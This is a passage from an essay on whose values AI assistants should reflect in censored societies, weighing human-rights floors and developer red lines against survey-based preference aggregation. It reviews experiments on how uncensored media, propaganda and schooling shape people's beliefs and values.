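Gabriel himself thinks it may be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus about AI. Companies and rich countries have written a large share of the existing ethical codes, and people who endorse "fairness" may mean different things by it.

### What developers rule out in advance

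OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, adapts its systems for particular countries and in early 2026 was piloting a version for students in Estonia. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out "red-line principles" that apply to every deployment, including those the company develops with governments. The company says it will not allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to erode participation in civic processes.

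The red lines come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how its models should behave. It also makes commitments that bind only OpenAI's own consumer products. In ChatGPT, localisation may change an answer's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts". If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI encourages other companies that build on its models to make the same commitments, but doesn't require it. A ministry that built its own assistant on OpenAI's models could therefore not use it for persecution, but might be free to omit the flood without telling anyone.

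The *Model Spec* also separates basic rights from other moral questions. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the assistant should say clearly that these are wrong, but it should normally describe the considerations about euthanasia without taking a side. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company keeps its fixed rules few because training models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

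OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow these statements of intent. The statements also illustrate only half of the position, the setting of limits. Public feedback influences the rest of the document, but OpenAI's staff write and approve it rather than settling its content by counting the public's views.

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a set of principles that drew partly on the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and it later replaced them. Its training method used such principles to compare possible answers and favour the better one, so rights influenced the model's behaviour but did not set a limit on it.

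### A floor of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose different limits and reject aligning AI with people's aggregated preferences. They think an AI system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers can judge all four without relying on popular approval: accuracy by the facts, competence by results, honesty by whether the system's statements match its own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably and impersonally.

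Their case against aggregation relies partly on surveys. About 30 per cent of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. A system faithful to local opinion would have to accommodate this view, which major AI companies publicly reject. Some of the other survey figures are less convincing. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but someone can say this without approving of it. A more relevant figure is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

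Kazeev and Phan regard such attitudes as rational adaptations to corrupt institutions, and argue that an AI system that adopted them would help those institutions survive. Sen had a similar worry about deprived people who accept an unequal order. Kazeev and Phan would not let any number of opinions override the human rights floor, but they leave a wide range of other questions to local values and do not propose giving anyone's opinion less weight.

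Their constraints can conflict when the law itself requires dishonesty. Suppose the government of the closed society passes a law about the flood:

- If the law forbids mentioning the death toll, the assistant should comply in the narrowest way the law allows and tell the user that a law affected the answer. If the law also forbids telling the user, the developer should publish a general description of the legal restrictions it applies in that country.
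- If the law says that any answer about the flood must deny that people died, the assistant should decline to discuss the flood.
- If the law requires the denial and also forbids silence, no answer satisfies all the constraints. The developer must then obey the law or leave the market, and Kazeev and Phan report that companies have done both.

An assistant that declines to answer stays honest, but the viewer still doesn't learn about the flood. Telling him that something is missing would help him more than silence, because he would at least know that state television might be leaving things out too.

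A larger difficulty is that this floor doesn't clearly protect minorities. If a published law banned a religion and applied to all its members alike, an assistant could help the police enforce it accurately, honestly and competently. Kazeev and Phan reply that a system needn't carry out every lawful request, and they would keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful behaviour. But then those limits, rather than the floor, would protect the minority, and they need their own justification.

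The same gap appears when they say developers should refuse to endorse caste segregation. They accept that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark, and they leave a question open to local values if no benchmark settles it and either answer respects the floor. An openly stated and evenly enforced rule of segregation does not seem to break any of their four commitments. Human rights give a more direct reason to reject it. A developer could adopt both floors, using human rights mainly against persecution and the four commitments mainly against falsehood.

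### Whether less Western models breach more rights

A floor would be especially useful if representing more of the world's opinions made AI systems more likely to endorse breaches of human rights. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested something close to this. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the countries that supply most participants in psychology research.

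They gave five language models questions from the World Values Survey, which covered people in 66 countries between 2017 and 2022. For each model, they ranked the countries by how closely their residents' answers matched the model's, then compared this ranking with measures such as how democratic each country was. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

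They then used three language models to judge whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration or of three regional charters, and took the majority verdict. The table includes results for the Universal Declaration and the declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

| Model | Correlation with being Western | Correlation with democracy | Answers judged to violate the Universal Declaration | Answers judged to violate the ASEAN declaration |
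|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights. This holds when they are compared with GPT-4, but GPT-3.5, whose answers followed the Western pattern most closely, did about as badly as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and worst of all under the ASEAN declaration. The study covered only five models, all now old, so GPT-4's better results might have nothing to do with whose values it reflected.

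The scoring is also doubtful. Three of the tested models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, served as the judges. Zhou and colleagues checked 150 verdicts by hand and found 91 per cent of them correct. But if about 14 per cent of the answers in that sample were violations, a judge that never flagged a violation would have been right 86 per cent of the time. The judges also flagged an answer saying that election officials "fairly often" prevent opposition candidates from running, although this is true in many countries and saying so does not endorse it.

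Other flagged answers are more worrying, such as agreement that a man who cannot father children "is not a real man". In the survey, people in less Western countries were more likely to give answers like the flagged ones. This suggests that representation and rights do conflict on some questions, but we can learn little from the study about how large the conflict is.

### What rights settle in three survey items

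The first item is "An AI system should help officials find and punish members of an unregistered religion." Human rights rule this out, since punishing people for their religion violates even Rawls's short list. OpenAI's red line against persecution covers it too.

The running item, "An AI assistant should decline to criticise the government of the user's country", is harder. Article 19 of the Universal Declaration protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek and receive information. But as Gabriel notes, human rights apply mainly to the relationship between states and individuals, so it is unclear what they require of an AI system. A company's assistant that keeps its political opinions to itself doesn't obviously violate anyone's rights.

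The item covers several kinds of behaviour. An assistant might give its own verdict on the government, answer a user who asks how many people died in the flood, or help someone write a complaint to a minister. Rights give a strong reason to reject a rule against answering the question or helping with the complaint, but they give little guidance on whether the assistant should offer its own verdict. The woman who ticked "agree" may have been thinking only of verdicts.

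OpenAI's rules leave a similar gap. The *Model Spec* says that refusing to discuss a polarising event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". But its rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, the lowest level of instruction, so localisation may override it. The principle that protects the balance of facts ranks higher, so localisation may override it only to comply with the law.

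The third item is "An assistant should value social harmony above open debate." Rights settle almost nothing about this item until someone specifies what the assistant would do. No right is at stake if it suggests a tactful way to raise an inheritance dispute with one's brothers, and Kazeev and Phan would treat the choice between direct and indirect communication as a legitimate difference in values. Refusing to help tenants organise a petition, however, would hinder their freedom of expression and association. International law also allows governments to restrict some speech when necessary for public order, so a developer can't reject every appeal to harmony. The developer would learn more by asking about the inheritance dispute and the petition separately.

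### When the rights themselves are in dispute

Free expression and political participation, the rights most relevant to the running example, are also among the most disputed. Rawls thought that Articles 3 to 18 of the Universal Declaration could count as human rights proper. That range includes freedom of religion (Article 18) but leaves out freedom of expression (Article 19) and the right to take part in government (Article 21). His list therefore protects the religious minority but omits the rights that would help someone find out about the flood. He did expect a decent government to hear dissent and answer it, but this falls short of a free press.

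The government of the closed society rejects limits that include Articles 19 and 21, and perhaps most of its residents do too. But if a developer leaves those articles out, whether assistants may discuss that government's failures depends on the count of people's views.

Defenders can point out that governments dispute these rights more in practice than in writing. Iran, Egypt and Vietnam are all parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects free expression and voting. Their disagreements with critics often concern the treaty's exceptions, such as the one for public order. But a government can sign a treaty it doesn't intend to follow, and its signature doesn't show what residents believe.

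A better reply is that the count depends on these rights. If a survey produces a rule that stops people learning about the flood, those people will find it harder to change their minds before the next survey. Someone who wants everyone's view to count therefore has a reason to protect access to information, even where most people oppose it. This reason doesn't depend on an existing consensus, but it is limited. It supports a right to learn the death toll and complain about it much more clearly than, say, a right to mock religion.

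Even with those rights included, the list covers too little to settle most questions. A developer can't use it to decide whether an assistant should mention a government's failures when nobody has asked, or how warmly it should describe a country's founder. In the earlier survey of 10,000 people, state teaching changed 600 answers, or six percentage points, which is enough to reverse the result on any closely divided question.

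The developer could lengthen the list, but Gabriel describes a trade-off. Negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but give little guidance about what a system should aim for. Positive rights, such as rights to health care and education, give more guidance but have less support in practice.

The floor therefore limits the harm propaganda can do through a survey, but it does not correct the answers propaganda has changed. Defenders may accept this, because nobody loses a basic right on the remaining questions. How much the uncorrected answers matter depends partly on how many of those 600 people would answer differently if they could read the foreign press.

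## Whether views change when people get uncensored information

Researchers can partly measure how many people in a closed society would express different views if they read the foreign press. They have given randomly chosen people a way around their country's censorship and compared them with people who did not get one.

The results could support either side. If residents stop agreeing with the survey item once they learn about events like the flood, their agreement probably depended on those facts being hidden, and correcting it looks like a service to them. If they read foreign newspapers for a year and still agree, their view is harder to dismiss as a product of censorship.

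Whether people change their minds after getting uncensored information is not an entirely reliable sign of whether propaganda shaped their earlier views. Those who do may have swapped one slanted source for another, and those who don't may have been so thoroughly indoctrinated that facts no longer make a difference, which was the awkward result of Brandt's test.

It also matters whether people's beliefs or their values change. An experiment might change the woman's belief that criticism leads to disorder without changing her values. If it records only that she supports her government less, nobody can tell which of the two changed.

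### Free access that few students used

The most informative experiment took place in Beijing. The economists Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in late 2015. Of these, 331 already used software to get round the Great Firewall, the system that blocks many foreign websites in China. Chen and Yang randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups:

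- One group received 18 months' free use of a fast circumvention tool worth $25 a month.
- Another received the tool and four months of encouragement to read foreign news.
- A third received the encouragement without the tool, so its members could not open the websites it recommended.
- The last group received neither.

For the first two months, the encouragement came in newsletters that introduced blocked websites, such as the free Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and pointed out that foreign and domestic outlets often report sensitive events differently. For the next two months, students could also earn $2.50 each time they answered quiz questions from the front page of the *Times*' Chinese edition. One question was about how much of China's groundwater was polluted.

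Giving students the free tool had little effect by itself. Only 55 per cent of those who received it without encouragement activated it. Ignored messages don't explain this, since 86 per cent of the students who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service at the same time activated that within a week. Regular users of the tool spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, mostly Google, social media and entertainment, and about 11 seconds a day on the *New York Times*.

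Chen and Yang doubt that fear kept the students from reading political news, partly because most participants who used the tool also visited pornographic websites with it, although they knew that it logged their browsing. That is weak evidence, since a student might reasonably think pornography less dangerous than political news. The quizzes are better evidence. The newsletters had made almost no difference, but once students could earn $2.50 from the quizzes, those with the tool began reading the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week. Such a small payment is unlikely to have overcome a serious fear of the police.

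The encouraged students also kept reading after the payments stopped. Counting those who never activated the tool, they averaged 3.4 minutes a week more on the *New York Times* than students with access alone. That is about a quarter of the roughly 13 minutes a week that paying subscribers in the United States spent on its website. The encouraged students read more when domestic media left more out. In the week of the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, they averaged about nine minutes, against about two for students with access alone, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

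When the free subscriptions ran out, Chen and Yang offered to renew them at a discount. About 23 per cent of the students who had received both access and encouragement paid to renew, and 52 per cent expected to keep their access, either by renewing or by buying another tool.

Their low demand for uncensored news could therefore change. More than 99% of the students knew about censorship, so ignorance of it doesn't explain the low demand. Chen and Yang think an important reason was that the students expected foreign outlets to add little to what they already read. After some months of reading those outlets, the encouraged students valued them more and trusted domestic ones less. The experiment can't rule out other explanations, such as habit.

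If the loyalist resembles these students, she may have chosen state television because she underestimates how much she would learn from foreign channels. That would weaken the earlier suggestion that her choice made her views more her own. Elster gave more weight to the preferences of people who had tried both ways of life. By that standard, a student who reads the foreign press for months and then loses interest has made a better-informed choice than one who never read it.

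The newsletters achieved little, which also matters for a developer that wants to inform its respondents. If the developer ended a survey with a link to an uncensored account of the flood, most answers would probably stay the same, because most people would not click the link.

### What changed among the students who read

Chen and Yang surveyed the students again after six and 18 months. By the end, those with both access and encouragement knew more about events that Chinese media had not covered, and no less about events the media had covered. They expected slower economic growth, trusted the government less and were more likely to plan on leaving the country. They were no more likely to report taking part in protests. In the published abstract, Chen and Yang (2019) call these changes "broad, substantial, and persistent".

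One measure of the effect's size ranks all participants by their answers, from most to least typical of censored students. In the 2018 draft, the median student with access and encouragement moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile. The shift looks modest partly because it includes students who never activated the tool. The encouraged students also made up over a third of the ranking, so when they moved up together, each rose fewer places than if they had moved up alone.

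Chen and Yang also calculate a persuasion rate, which is the effect of actually using the tool divided by the share of people who did not already hold the view. If 60 per cent of students trust the government at first and using the tool reduces this by 27 percentage points, the persuasion rate for distrust is 27 ÷ 60, or 45 per cent. The median rate across their outcomes was 44.8 per cent, much higher than researchers have usually found for media in democracies.

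Before the experiment, Chen and Yang tested whether students would answer sincerely about one statement, "I completely trust the central government of China." They asked half the students directly. They gave the others a list that included the statement and asked only how many items they agreed with, so nobody could tell whether a particular student had rejected it. When asked directly, 68.9 per cent did not completely trust the government, compared with an estimated 69.7 per cent of those given the list. So preference falsification seems to have been slight among these students, at least on this question. But admitting to less than complete trust is fairly safe, and people might be more guarded about a harsher statement.

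The students' new beliefs were not always more accurate, even though Chen and Yang paid them for good forecasts. The encouraged students predicted that the Shanghai stock index would end 2017 at 3,046, about 317 points lower than they would have guessed otherwise. It ended at 3,307, so reading foreign news made their forecast worse. It also made them too optimistic about growth in the United States. Chen and Yang warn that becoming more like the students who already bypassed censorship does not necessarily mean getting closer to the truth. A developer therefore can't treat the view people hold after reading an uncensored newspaper as the informed preference Harsanyi had in mind.

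### Beliefs, values and answers that mix them

Most of the questions in the Beijing surveys are hard to classify as being about either beliefs or values. The table sorts some of them by what they seem to measure.

| Question | What it seems to measure | Effect of access with encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Seven quizzes on censored events | Knowledge | 0.9 more correct answers |
| China's economic growth in 2017 | Belief | Forecast 0.9 percentage points lower |
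| Government's economic performance, out of 10 | Belief, judged by some standard | 1.25 points lower |
| Trust in the central government, out of 10 | Mostly belief | 1.58 points lower |
| Whether the political system needs fundamental change | Belief and value | More agreement |
| Importance of living in a democratic society | Closest to value | Higher |
| Plan to apply to a foreign graduate school | Intention | 13.5 percentage points more likely |

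The evidence that beliefs changed is strong, but the evidence that values changed is much weaker and depends largely on the question about democracy. A student's answer to that question could rise because she had begun to care about having a say in government for its own sake, which would be a new value. It could also rise without any new value, if she had always cared about honest officials, learned that hers had been hiding things, and concluded that elections would keep them honest.

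On Chen and Yang's standardised scales, political attitudes moved about twice as far as knowledge, by 0.85 standard deviations compared with 0.41. This difference may come mainly from the quizzes used to measure knowledge, because a few quizzes capture only a little of what someone learns in a year of reading. It could also mean that the students absorbed the newspaper's outlook along with its facts.

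For the survey item, the results suggest that uncensored news could well change what residents believe about their government. They do not show whether a resident who came to distrust the government would also want her assistant to criticise it. Like the reader in the earlier example, she might think the government dishonest and still prefer assistants built abroad to stay out of the matter.

### Paid reading as an influence of its own

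A critic could say that Chen and Yang did not free anyone from influence, because they chose a newspaper, promoted it for four months and paid students to read it. We would call it propaganda if a government did the same with its own newspaper.

The experiment tests part of this charge. Students in the third group received the same encouragement but could not open the websites, and they ended up almost the same as students who had received nothing. So the newsletters did not change political attitudes by themselves, and students were not just telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. The experiment separates the effect of reading from the effect of the money less cleanly, because only students who could open the newspaper could easily earn the money. But a few dollars seem unlikely to have lowered anyone's trust in the government a year later.

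The choice of newspaper is a bigger problem. Chen and Yang wanted an outlet with plenty of news about China that domestic media would not print, and such news is mostly bad. Someone who learns about another country only from its scandals will think worse of it than she should, even if every report is true. The overly gloomy stock market forecasts fit this explanation. No group received the same payments to read a more balanced source, such as a digest that included the government's replies, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from learning censored facts and how much from reading mostly bad news.

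Yet the encouragement differed from state propaganda in a way that matters on historical accounts of autonomy. The students could still read everything they had read before, and they could stop whenever they liked, as many did. Those who carried on for a year without payment, and then spent their own money, at least showed that they did not resent the influence. Mele would also struggle to find anything that bypassed their reasoning.

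### From Beijing students to everyone else

About four-fifths of the participants attended a university that Chen and Yang describe as the most liberal in China. Of those recruited there, 22 per cent already used tools to bypass censorship, compared with roughly 5 per cent of Chinese city-dwellers in a survey at about that time.

It is unclear which way this biases the results. Able and curious students may respond more to new information than other people would, but these students were also fairly well informed to start with, and many came from families that did well under the existing system. Chen and Yang found larger effects among students who began with less knowledge, more favourable views of the government, lower family incomes or no parent in the Communist Party. This suggests that the effect on the wider population could be larger, if people read uncensored news. However, Chen and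 Yang tested many such differences at once and advise caution in interpreting them. They also lost touch with about a quarter of the participants before the final survey, at similar rates in every group.

The 45 per cent persuasion rate does not imply that 540 of the 1,200 residents of a closed society who agreed with the item in the earlier example would change their minds. The rate describes students who used the tool because of the experiment, and it comes from different questions. Most residents might never read the foreign press even if they could.

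Students might not hear censored news from friends either. When a student with access learned about a censored event, her roommate became only about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it. Chen and Yang used such figures to simulate giving every student free access. The share who could answer a question about the Panama Papers, a leak about the hidden wealth of politicians and others, would rise by only three percentage points. If every student were also encouraged to use the access, the share would reach 98 per cent. This assumes that the government would not change its behaviour, which is generous.

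### Russian viewers who became firmer supporters

In Russia, independent news has sometimes strengthened people's support for the government. Cable companies dropped TV Rain, an independent television channel, under government pressure in 2014, and it then survived online behind a paywall. *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* (Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with the channel before the parliamentary election of September 2016.

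In the first, they randomly chose 15 of 42 medium-sized cities to receive a free month of the channel, and advertised the offer on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. On average, this had no clear effect on the vote for United Russia, the ruling party. But the campaign raised the party's vote where more than about 20 per cent of registered voters had supported it in 2011, and lowered it where fewer than about 11 per cent had.

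People probably did not change their votes because of what they saw on the channel. TV Rain's website had about 3,600 visitors a day from the average city, and the campaign raised page views by about 11 per cent. If visitors increased by the same proportion, roughly 400 more people visited each day. Yet the estimates imply about three extra votes for United Russia per 100 registered voters in a district at the 20 per cent mark, which would mean thousands of votes across a whole city at that level. The advertisements, which appeared about 1.5 million times per city, may have had more effect than the programmes. They provoked arguments on VKontakte, and government supporters may have turned out to vote because they felt their side was under attack.

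For the second experiment, Enikolopov and colleagues telephoned 1,211 internet users in 12 of the cities that had not received the offer, and sent two-thirds of them a code for a free month. After the election they managed to interview 483 of these people again. The results depended on where people got their news:

- Among those who got news from social media, people who had planned to vote for United Russia became about a third likelier to do so if they had received a code. Other people's votes did not clearly change.
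- Among those who relied on television, newspapers and other sources instead, a code reduced the chance of voting for United Russia by about 25 percentage points, whatever people had planned.

The second figure is doubtful because receiving a code led only about 14 per cent of people to start watching the channel, and an offer is unlikely to change more votes than it creates viewers. The offer could have had a larger effect if some people watched without saying so, or talked about the offer without watching. With only about 190 people in this part of the analysis, chance may also have exaggerated the effect.

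Neither experiment measured beliefs or values directly. A supporter who votes because of the campaign has not necessarily changed her mind, and may have learned no new facts. The results do show that contact with an independent source need not weaken a view, though it did in a different setting. Enikolopov and other colleagues had earlier found that in 1999, when Russian television was much freer, access to the independent channel NTV reduced the main pro-government party's share of the vote by 8.9 percentage points.

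*Puncturing the Propaganda Bubble* describes a six-week experiment with 1,176 Russian adults. For four weeks, some participants analysed how state television reported the news, and others compared its coverage with that of more balanced, non-government television. Two weeks later, these participants knew more about the news and supported the regime less. Those who had made the comparison also watched more independent media. But the participants watched as much state television as before, and their opinion of it had not changed.

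Analysing the news in this way reduced support even though participants kept their usual source. They may have changed their minds partly by paying closer attention to its reports. That is closer to the reflection Christman's test requires than to simply being given missing facts, although participants had learned some facts too.

The effects of watching TV Rain were concentrated among people who were already somewhat sceptical of state media. Chen and Yang instead found larger changes among students who had viewed the government more favourably. This may be because the students read uncensored news for many months, while TV Rain's new viewers had only a few weeks in the middle of an election, when people are thinking about which side they are on. The students who were already critical also had less room on the survey's scales to become more critical. Nobody can yet use a person's present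 support for a government to predict how she would respond to uncensored news.

### Foreign media that made a government more popular

For decades, most East Germans could watch West German television. The main exceptions lived around Dresden and in the far north-east, where the signal was too weak. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this difference in reception to study how West German television affected young East Germans shortly before the Berlin Wall fell. They found that watching it made them *more* satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of the regime.

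Their explanation is that people mostly watched West German television for entertainment, which made a dull life easier to bear. The Beijing students who received only access also used it for videos and social media, and didn't read the news. Open access therefore doesn't necessarily lead to informed opinion. But we can't infer from this how East Germans would have responded to the news, and being more content with one's life is not a judgement on whether a government deserves criticism.

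In *Information from Abroad*, Huang and Yeh (2017) gave Chinese internet users foreign media articles about other countries and let some of them choose which to read. Those who were critical of China tended to choose articles favourable to other countries, yet their opinion of China improved after reading them.

Huang and Yeh suggest that these readers had an unrealistically rosy picture of life abroad, one common in China, so even a fairly favourable report in a serious newspaper was less flattering than they had imagined. If so, the readers used facts to correct a false belief, and the government benefited.

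In the closed society, some residents who *disagree* with the survey item may do so because they imagine that countries with a free press have no corruption. A developer who tried to estimate informed views by correcting only the mistakes that favour the government would bias the results in one direction while claiming to make them more accurate. However, Huang and Yeh measured opinions soon after people had read a few articles, so the effect they found may have been brief.

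### Lessons that outlast the classroom

A state education lasts for years, much longer than experiments with newspapers and television, which last for months. To study its effects, researchers have to find cases in which governments changed what schools taught.

China introduced new politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010, in different years in different provinces, so students of almost the same age studied different material depending on where they lived. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed undergraduates at Peking University who had studied either the old or the new books. Those who had used the new books viewed China's system of government more favourably, regarded it as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, as the reform's planners had intended. The books did not change some other attitudes, including those towards the environment.

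Elster, following Veyne, doubted that rulers could deliberately produce beliefs that suit them. But in the textbook study, officials wrote down what they wanted students to think, and students moved towards it on several subjects. The study compared two versions of a state curriculum, so it probably understates the effect of having a state curriculum at all. However, Chen and Yang, who also worked on the textbook study, report that uncensored news had a higher persuasion rate than the new textbooks did among very similar students, so what officials had taught them could apparently still be corrected.

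Again, beliefs and values are mixed. The view that China is already democratic is mostly a belief about China, or about what "democratic" means. Scepticism about markets may rest on a belief about how they work or on a greater concern for equality.

Some teaching lasts much longer. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were markedly more anti-Semitic than those born earlier or later. The Germans raised under the Nazis had by then lived with a free press and extensive teaching about the Nazis' crimes, for half a century in the West and for some years in the East. Their views seem more likely to have lasted because some early teaching is hard to undo. A view's survival after people get uncensored information therefore may not show that it is really their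 own.

East Germany is a less extreme case. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, compared East and West Germans in 1997 and 2002. East Germans were considerably more likely to think that the state, rather than individuals, should provide for people who are old, ill or out of work. The difference was larger among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that it would take one or two generations to disappear.

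These answers are closer to values than most of the others, and they outlasted the censorship by more than a decade. This suggests that communism shaped what East Germans cared about, as well as what they believed, but only if the two populations would have had similar attitudes had Germany not been divided. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020) dispute this in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*. The regions that became East Germany already had more working-class residents and more support for the Communist Party before the Nazis came to power. About a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the Wall went up in 1961, and they were not a random selection.

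Even if communism did cause the difference, it may not have done so through propaganda. East Germans had lived with guaranteed jobs and then, after 1990, with mass unemployment. Someone who has lived with both and wants the state to provide more may be drawing on that experience, like Elster's farm labourer who goes back to the countryside and still prefers the city. The survey answers don't show whether a respondent learned her view this way or is repeating what she heard at school.

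### An experiment that would tell us more

A better experiment would recruit adults of all ages and levels of education and pay every group to read the same amount. One group might read a foreign newspaper critical of the government, another a domestic newspaper, and a third a digest that reports the same events with the government's replies. If the first group's views changed much more than the third's, the selection of news would explain a good deal of the difference.

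The researchers would also have to ask about beliefs and values separately. They could ask participants whether they think open criticism leads to disorder, and then ask a question that tells them which facts to assume: "Suppose criticism made riots slightly more likely, but made it much harder for officials to hide their negligence. Should an assistant then decline to criticise the government?" Everyone would answer both questions and the original item before and after the months of reading.

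Suppose 1,000 participants agree with the item at first and 400 of them later change their minds. If 350 of those 400 give the same answer as before to the question with fixed facts, and most of them have changed their belief about disorder, then the information has mainly corrected beliefs. If most of the 400 also change their answer to that question, their values have probably shifted, and a developer would need a further reason to prefer the new values to the old ones.

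The 600 who still agree would have read the other side's case for months, so it would be harder to dismiss their view as mere ignorance. But their schooling might still have left them unable to take that case seriously. Researchers could ask them to describe the best argument against their view and have someone who accepts that argument judge their answers, which might help show whether this had happened.

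Chen and Yang's final survey took place just as the free access ended. Another survey after a year without access would show whether the new views lasted once people had returned to their old surroundings, as in Elster's test. Researchers could also remind participants of their original answers and ask which answer they would want a developer to use. Many people might choose their later answer just because it is what they now think, but if someone preferred her earlier answer, that would strongly suggest something had gone wrong.

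This kind of study would be difficult to run in a closed society. Political pressure forced Chen and Yang to stop recruiting at their second university, even though circumvention tools were cheap and widely tolerated in the country at the time. In Russia, the government shut down nearly all the remaining independent media, including TV Rain, in March 2022. Researchers could still study recent emigrants or small samples of volunteers whose safety they can protect, but both groups would probably be more curious about foreign news than the people whose answers the developer wants to understand.

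## Whether the same standard condemns opinion formed by commercial media

Chen and Yang paid Beijing students to read a foreign newspaper, and some of the students' opinions changed. Two American political scientists borrowed the method in 2020. They paid regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative television network, to watch its rival CNN, and some of the viewers' opinions changed too. If the Beijing result suggests that censorship had shaped the students' opinions, the American result suggests the same of Fox News and its viewers. Yet hardly anyone proposes giving Fox viewers less say than other people in how AI systems behave.

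The symmetry objection uses cases like this against anyone who would discount propaganda-shaped views:

1. A developer adopts a standard that discounts a sincere view if an organisation with its own interests did much to form it, by choosing what the person would and would not hear.
2. Commercial media in democracies form many sincere views in this way.
3. The standard therefore discounts many views in democracies as well as in closed societies.
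4. It would be wrong to discount those views in democracies.
5. The developer should therefore give up the standard.

Someone who wants to keep discounting views shaped by propaganda could deny premise 2 by arguing that commercial media have little influence, or deny premise 4 and discount the views of people in democracies too. They could also change the standard to include something worse that closed societies do, such as punishing critics. The objection doesn't apply to a developer who relies only on a human rights floor, because that developer doesn't consider where a view came from.

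### Wants that producers create

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar complaint about consumer goods in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that producers in a rich country also create many of the wants they satisfy, largely through advertising. He was replying to economists who had long defended growing production on the grounds that people wanted the goods. Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots. If the demons came on their own, we should applaud anyone who found him a shirt. But if the effort to supply shirts stirred up the demons, the man might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

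In a passage Lipton quotes in *The Mythology of Affluence*, Galbraith says that for a person's wants to be urgent, "they must be original with himself". A government that teaches people to approve of its rules and then cites their approval is much like a manufacturer who advertises shirts and then cites the demand for them.

Friedrich Hayek, another economist, replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that hardly any want would meet Galbraith's condition. People are probably born wanting little more than food, shelter and sex, and learn to want nearly everything else from others. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but it doesn't follow that the wish to read them is unimportant. Hayek granted that producers try to shape people's tastes, but he thought each producer was only one influence among many, so none could decide what a particular person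 would want.

Hayek seems right that people can learn a want from someone else and still make it their own, and the same is true of opinions. His point about competition explains why an advertisement leaves people fairly free, but it doesn't apply to the pupil, whose government has no competitors. A developer could therefore accept Hayek's argument about advertising and still discount the pupil's view.

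### News without a censor

In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that American news could serve powerful interests without any censor. They described five filters that decide which stories reach the public:

- Large companies and rich people own the main outlets.
- The outlets need advertisers, who dislike programmes that put audiences off buying things.
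- Reporters rely on governments and companies for a steady supply of information.
- Powerful groups can make trouble for an outlet with complaints, lawsuits and threats.
- Anti-communism, which most journalists took for granted at the time, made some stories easy to print and others suspect.

In *Manufacturing Consent*, Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky compared news coverage of a priest whom the Polish secret police murdered in 1984 with coverage of a hundred religious people murdered in Latin America, mostly under governments that the United States supported. By their count, major American outlets gave the priest more coverage than the hundred others combined. Part of the gap may be because the Polish government put the killers on trial, which gave reporters something to cover.

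If Herman and Chomsky are right, many outlets can compete and still leave out the same things. That weakens Hayek's defence, at least on subjects where owners and advertisers share an interest. Commercial filtering may also be harder to notice than censorship. Nearly all the students in Beijing knew that their government censored the news, whereas an American might read the same newspaper for years without wondering what its advertisers would dislike. The American's opinions could therefore do worse on Colburn's test, which is about covert influence.

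But Herman and Chomsky studied what outlets published, and premise 2 is also about what audiences come to believe. Testing that requires changing what people watch or read.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, did this with 763 regular Fox News viewers. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. The participants reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 per cent called themselves Republicans, according to the journalism magazine CJR (2022).

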